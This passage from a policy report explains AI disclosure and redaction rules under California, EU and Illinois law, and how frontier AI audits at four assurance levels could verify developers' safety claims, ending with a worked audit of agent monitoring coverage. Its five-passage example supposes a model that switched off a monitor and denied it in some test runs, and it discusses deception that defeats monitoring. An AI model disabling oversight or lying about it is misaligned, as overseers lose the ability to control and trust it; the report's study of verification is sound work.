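In the invented April break-in, the example developer's logs contain Dutch patients' medication records. EU privacy law restricts what the company may do with them, but it generally permits a company to use personal data where an EU or national legal duty requires it, with extra conditions for health records. Before sending the logs, the company can replace patients' names with codes and remove details that the AI Office doesn't need. A duty under Californian law wouldn't give the same permission, but the company can complete California's short incident form without identifying any patient.

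#### Legal privilege

American law protects confidential conversations in which a client seeks a lawyer's advice. The best argument for this is that a company might otherwise avoid asking whether it had broken the law. The protection doesn't cover the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). If an engineer tells the company's lawyer that a monitor was off for ten days, the company can withhold the lawyer's notes, but it must still hand over the monitor's logs if a regulator is otherwise entitled to them. Sending ordinary test results to a lawyer doesn't protect them either.

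Legal privilege is a better reason to withhold documents from evaluators. If a developer voluntarily shows an evaluator a lawyer's memo, an opponent in a later lawsuit may argue that the developer has given up the privilege and must hand over the memo. Anthropic's decision to keep privileged material from METR is therefore reasonable.

Legal privilege is narrower in the EU. In *Akzo Nobel v. Commission* (2010), the EU's highest court held that privilege doesn't cover communications with in-house lawyers in the Commission's competition investigations. The Commission would probably take the same view in an investigation under the AI Act.

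#### National security

Developers have their clearest case for secrecy when the information concerns nuclear weapons. American law restricts information about how to design these weapons, even if no government official produced it. A developer could therefore commit a crime by publishing a useful answer its model gave about warhead design.

Claims that a redaction protects national security need more scrutiny. SB 53 lets a company make such redactions without first asking an official whether the information is sensitive, and a company could claim that almost any test result would help a foreign rival. The Code of Practice is stricter about the AI Office's copy of a model report, allowing only the redactions that national security laws require.

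#### Competition law

American and European competition laws forbid rivals from making agreements that restrict competition, and exchanging plans can be evidence of such an agreement. If several laboratories told each other when they planned to release their next models and then all delayed, they would run a serious legal risk, even if they delayed to allow more time for safety tests.

Competition law gives developers a reason to be careful about what they tell each other, but not a reason to refuse a regulator. For example, a company can send the AI Office its forecast of when it will reach the next capability tier and leave the date out of the public summary. Warning a rival about a prompt that defeats both companies' safeguards is legally much less risky than sharing a launch date. In 2014 the American competition authorities said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information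 were unlikely to raise competition concerns, and the same reasoning should cover most warnings about AI safeguards.

### State and federal law

Valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call *pre-emption*. A developer could therefore refuse to comply with a state disclosure rule if Congress had banned such rules, or if a federal law made compliance impossible. Until a single national rule exists, preferring one doesn't excuse developers from state laws, though they can fairly argue that it would be simpler.

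President Trump tried to limit state regulation of AI with an executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. It is also doubtful that the FCC, which regulates communications networks, has the power to set such a standard for AI models.

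The White House Accord doesn't displace any state law. The FRONTIER Act's proposed ban on new state obligations would have much more force if Congress passed it.

SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. Suppose the example developer tests its model's hacking skills for the Defense Department under a contract that forbids it to reveal the results. It could leave those results out of its public report, but the contract wouldn't justify leaving out a separate biology test that it ran for itself.

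### How to withhold information

#### California's redaction rule

SB 53 lets a developer redact documents it publishes where "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what it wants to protect. It must keep the redacted text for five years.

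In a useful redaction notice, a developer might write, "We removed two sentences about how we detect the copying of weights, because they would help an attacker avoid detection." A reader can judge whether that reason makes sense. She would learn much less from "Redacted for security", and the developer would struggle to show that it couldn't have said more.

The list doesn't include some reasons companies might want to use, such as embarrassment, a confidentiality agreement with a supplier or compliance with foreign law. A company that wants to keep Dutch patients' data out of a published report should omit the data when writing it, since the act doesn't require the report to include such data.

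The redaction rule also covers only published documents, so it doesn't let a company redact an incident report to the Office of Emergency Services. But the form requires so little information that a company can often comply without mentioning its secrets.

Members of the public can't challenge a redaction under the act, because only the attorney general can sue. They can complain to him, and he can try to obtain the original text with an investigative subpoena, as he did to seek information from OpenAI. A court could then compare the text with the company's reasons for redacting it. An unjustified redaction could make the document non-compliant and cost a large developer up to $1 million. But no official receives the full text automatically, so an unjustified redaction may go unnoticed until the company is free to delete the original.

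#### Europe's confidentiality duty

The EU generally lets regulators see companies' secrets but requires them to keep those secrets confidential. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the act must protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. A company therefore can't refuse a valid request from the AI Office just because the answer contains a trade secret.

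A developer can argue that a request from the European Commission goes further than necessary. If the Commission fines the developer for refusing, the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

Outsiders can also challenge secrecy in the EU, where any resident can ask the Commission for documents it holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. An applicant can ask it to reconsider and then go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman. The Commission would probably refuse most requests for full model reports, but an applicant can make it defend the refusal. In California, outsiders can't request incident reports this way because the state exempts them from its public-records law.

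### Five passages from one model report

Suppose the example developer has written one detailed report for its release on 1 March 2027. It will send the full version to the AI Office and publish a shorter one to comply with SB 53. Its lawyers want to cut five passages.

| Passage | Public version | AI Office's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Training took 3 × 10^26 operations | May cut | Must keep |
| With the model, 34% of biology graduates completed the planning exercise, against 20% with a search engine; it helped most with one named step | May cut the step but should keep the result | Must keep |
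| An alarm sounds if more than 5 gigabytes leave the weights server in a day | May cut | Must keep |
| A named company supplied medical texts for training | May cut, though AB 2013 may require the name elsewhere | Must keep |
| In four of 200 runs, the model switched off a monitor and denied it | Must keep | Must keep |

A developer can most easily leave out the *training compute*, because SB 53 doesn't require it in the report. The exact figure might also be a trade secret, since a rival could use it to estimate the cost of training. Readers will still know that it exceeds 10^26 operations, because that is the threshold for being a frontier developer. The AI Office needs the figure to apply the rules on systemic risk and can request it as part of the technical documentation.

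The company may remove details of the biological test that would help an attacker, such as the step where the model was most useful, because publishing them could endanger the public. But SB 53 requires a summary of the results, and these two percentages contain no information about how to make a weapon. They also show that the model fell only slightly short of the company's threshold, which was a doubling of the success rate. The word "summary" gives the company some room to publish only "below the threshold", but it should publish the percentages anyway, because readers need them to check that claim.

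The security measure is a clear case for redaction. A thief who knew the alarm's limit could copy 4 gigabytes a day without setting it off. In the public version, the company can disclose that it monitors unusual transfers but leave out the limit. The AI Office needs the limit to judge whether the monitoring would work, and Article 78 requires the Office to keep it secret.

The example developer can omit the *supplier's name* from the model report without claiming a trade secret, because SB 53 doesn't require it there. But AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the "sources or owners" of training datasets. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary under that law refers to broad categories, such as data from partnerships. The example developer could do the same, although a court might later decide that the law requires names. Promising the supplier confidentiality wouldn't override the statute.

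The *embarrassing failure* has to stay in both versions. The company ran the test as part of its assessment of whether the model could escape human control, so the result belongs in the summary that SB 53 requires. The company can remove the exact commands the model used to switch off the monitor, because others might copy them. If it removed the failure itself and told readers that the model had passed its tests, it would risk penalties for an incomplete report and for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. It could leave out a failure unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as inventing film reviews, because SB 53 doesn't require it to report that.

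The company can't cut any of the five passages from both versions. The only exception would be something like the answer about warhead design, if national security law forbade the company to share it with European officials.

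## Auditing a developer's claims

A developer can comply with every disclosure rule and still mislead readers of its reports. A figure may be wrong because somebody made a mistake or lied. It may also be accurate but unrepresentative, which is harder to notice.

Brundage and colleagues call this second problem an *abstraction error*, in which a finding is right about what an assessor examined but wrong about the company as a whole. For example, the assessor may examine the best-behaved of a company's many models, or the company may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out when other software splits the job into small steps. A company may also protect its paid interface well but its training machines badly, so a thief can take the weights without going through the interface.

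### How an audit differs from a test

An auditor checks whether a company's claims are true, which is different from testing what a model does. Suppose the example developer claims that it never releases a model before its safety team has approved the test results. Nobody can check this by prompting the model. An auditor would use the company's written release procedure as the standard, compare the dates of the approvals with the dates of the releases, and ask the people who signed whether they had read the results. She might also test the model, but only as one piece of evidence. She would then report her conclusion and how confident she is in it.

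Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both of which must be based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". They want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses its computing hardware and who makes its decisions. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. According to their comparison, the California and New York laws do not cover the social harms, so an audit that checked only compliance with those laws would miss them.

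### Four levels of assurance

Financial auditors distinguish between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance so that readers know how much to rely on an auditor's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Each level includes the access auditors get at the level before it.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
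|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; raw chain of thought; written statements and a few interviews | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | Problems in anything she didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
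| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

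At AAL-1, the auditor relies mostly on what the company tells her and looks for glaring problems. A typical conclusion would be that she found no evidence in three weeks that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, she relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She reruns a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the model she examined is the one on sale. Audits at both levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but will often miss deliberate deception.

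The top two levels deal with deliberate deception. An AAL-3 auditor could report that the company had done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. An AAL-4 verdict should convince even a reader who assumes the company will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need that much confidence to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

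The paper, published in January 2026, describes AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice and counts METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage risk report among the earliest examples. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. METR's access at Anthropic since October looks closer to AAL-2, but access alone isn't enough to reach that level. The auditor also has to repeat the company's tests and check that the model matches the one in the product.

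Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates are loose. The labels could also mislead customers, because a level describes how thorough the audit was, not what it found. A company could truthfully advertise an AAL-2 audit even if the audit had severely criticised it.

### What stands in the way of AAL-3 and AAL-4

Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain. The hardest problem is proving that nothing has been left out of the audit. An employee can carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, and testing the remaining models would not reveal it.

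*Compute accounting* would help expose secret models. The auditor adds up all the work the company's chips could have done and subtracts the work she can explain. Suppose the example developer's chips can perform 10^27 operations in a year, and the auditor can explain 95% of them from its records. The other 5 × 10^25 would be enough to train a model at five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. To rule out a secret run above that threshold, she would have to account for 99% of the chips' capacity and have a reason to trust the records.

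The evidence that would settle such questions is often what a company most wants to protect. A possible solution is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets a company prove a statement about its data mathematically without revealing the data. Researchers have not yet made these proofs efficient enough for practical use at this scale. Paying employees who report hidden models would be much simpler, and a company could start now.

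Continuous monitoring is the remaining obstacle, because a company can change a filter in seconds and an auditor's verdict can go out of date the same day. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each verdict list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them changes, but nobody has agreed how large a change should count.

### What the law requires

Three American state laws passed in 2026 deal with audits, but only the Illinois one requires any company to have one.

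| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Large frontier developers need a yearly audit from 2028 | Auditors who check compliance with state law must register from 2029 | The state designates expert "independent verification organizations" |
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The client | The client |
| Who gets the report | State officials; the public, in redacted form | The audited company | No rule |
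| After a bad report | The attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the act | No penalty for the company | No penalty for the company |

Under the Illinois law, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and assesses its internal controls for compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*, a software vendor's summary, adds that the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive both. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that only the attorney general can enforce the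 law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. It compares the law with the audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. The change is real but narrower than what Brundage and colleagues propose, because a company with a vague safety framework will pass the audit easily.

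California's governor signed both of the state's acts on 9 September. AB 1405 regulates the auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, in the preceding 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The final act bars them only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could give the company a favourable report and accept a job there days later.

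Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting AB 1405's independence rules. This should make it easier for the big accounting firms to enter the field, though knowing how to audit a balance sheet doesn't prepare them to evaluate an AI model. The act requires each audit team to have the expertise needed for its subject, but for accountants the profession's general rule on competence replaces that requirement.

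SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the act's author, says the act takes effect on 1 January, but the state has until the start of 2028 to set the criteria for designating these organisations. They will report to the state every year on their methods and funding, but don't have to include what they found at particular companies.

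Lawsuits may be a company's main incentive to take part. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor worked to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The wording refers to the audit taking place, whatever its result, so a company might cite an audit that went badly, though the other side would then want to see the report.

Neither Californian act gives auditors the right to see anything. AB 1405 requires auditors to describe in their report any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. This would be a useful warning to the public, but auditors only have to give the report to the company.

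If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, its ban on new state obligations could block the Illinois audits before they start, because a duty that begins in 2028 seems more likely to count as new than one already in force.

The White House Accord is unenforceable and weaker than any of these laws. Its signatories pledged to work with an outside "auditor or evaluator", according to NPR, so a company could keep the promise without commissioning an audit.

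### Who should pay

There are good reasons for AI developers to pay for their own audits. Companies already pay the auditors who check their accounts, and manufacturers pay organisations such as Underwriters Laboratories to certify their goods. Developers have the money, and they benefit if an audit reassures customers and insurers. Fees would also let audit firms hire people without waiting for a donor or a government budget. Both Californian acts allow the audited company to pay, and SB 813 forbids only payment that depends on the result.

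An auditor whose fee is fixed this year can still want next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose auditors failed to expose false accounts, as warnings about audit firms that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An AI auditor would struggle to stay below either limit. If one firm audited all six signatories of the accord for equal fees and did no other work, each would supply about 17% of its fees.

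A large consulting firm would pass this test easily but may sell the developer other services, as Accenture does with Anthropic. A small nonprofit has nothing else to sell but may depend on the developer in other ways. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but they give it some free computing power to use their products. It has disclosed that this and its access to unpublished models encourage "a cordial relationship". NPR reports that METR also shares a research centre with some AI company employees, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies.

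Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays her. A developer could pay a fixed levy to a public body, which would then appoint the auditor and decide whether to reappoint her. The industry would still bear the cost, but a company could not drop an auditor who criticised it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at AAL-3 to be paid by a source other than the audited company, and they want a body to inspect auditors at every level. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron collapsed. It is a sensible precedent, though they concede that financial auditing still has conflicts of interest.

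### Too few auditors

The shortage of auditors should be a bigger constraint than money. A $1 million audit would cost the example developer 0.17% of its yearly revenue, and even a $5 million audit would cost less than 1%. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom has pushed for verification organisations, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many of them test models and have never examined a company's management. Strict rules on independence would further reduce the number of eligible auditors.

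Small organisations also have little power to insist on good terms. SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but was then given only four days. An audit at even the lowest assurance level usually takes a few weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that this will change only if the law requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be. Illinois has introduced part of such a mandate, but it could worsen the shortage of auditors at first, since several large companies will need them at once.

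Lawsuits may also discourage auditors. A company whose share price fell after a critical report could sue the small firm that published it. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who follow recognised practice, but warn against a rule so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when something goes wrong.

### One claim, from wording to verdict

Suppose the example developer's safety framework promises that "we monitor our internal AI agents". In April 2028 its first Illinois auditor must decide whether the company kept this promise. The wording is so vague that monitoring one agent would arguably satisfy it. She and the company therefore agree on a version she can check: from January to March, the company's monitoring software recorded every run by every agent on the company's own computers, and an employee reviewed each alert within 24 hours.

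She needs a list of all the runs. The company offers the monitor's log, but that log contains only the runs the monitor recorded, so a sample from it would show perfect coverage even if the monitor had missed some. She asks instead for the records of the *scheduler*, the program that assigns work to the company's chips. She copies these from the original system herself because the experiments on falsified answers suggest that she might not notice if somebody sent her altered records.

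| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs in the scheduler's records | 120,000 |
| Runs in the monitor's log | 118,200 |
| Missing runs that somebody cancelled before they started | 300 |
| Missing runs that took place unmonitored | 1,500 |
| Alerts she sampled | 150, all reviewed within 24 hours |

The auditor learns from interviews that the gap arose because one team moved its agents to a new group of machines in February and nobody installed the monitor there. About 1.3% of runs were unmonitored. If she had checked only 100 runs at random from the scheduler's list, she would have had a 28% chance of missing the problem.

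The auditor found no late reviews in her sample of 150 alerts, so the alerts raise no concern. If 2% of all reviews had been late, she would have had only about a 5% chance of finding none in the sample. She can't rule out a lower rate of late reviews.

She concludes that the claim about coverage is false as worded. The monitor recorded 98.7% of runs but missed 1,500 on one group of machines. She found no evidence of late reviews, and can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% were late. She gives moderate assurance, at AAL-2, and lists one important assumption, that the company runs no agents on machines outside the scheduler's records. An AAL-3 auditor would also check that assumption by accounting for all the chips. An AAL-1 auditor would probably have read the monitoring policy, interviewed the manager in charge and found nothing wrong.

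The company installs the missing software in May, before the report is final. The auditor should record the repair but leave the verdict for January to March unchanged, because the agents did run unmonitored in those months. The company may want to redact the total number of runs, since rivals could use it to infer how heavily the company relies on agents, but it can still publish the percentage.

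The verdict would no longer apply if the company replaced the monitor or added more machines. It also doesn't establish that the monitor would recognise an agent sabotaging the company's code, which is a separate claim that the company hasn't made.
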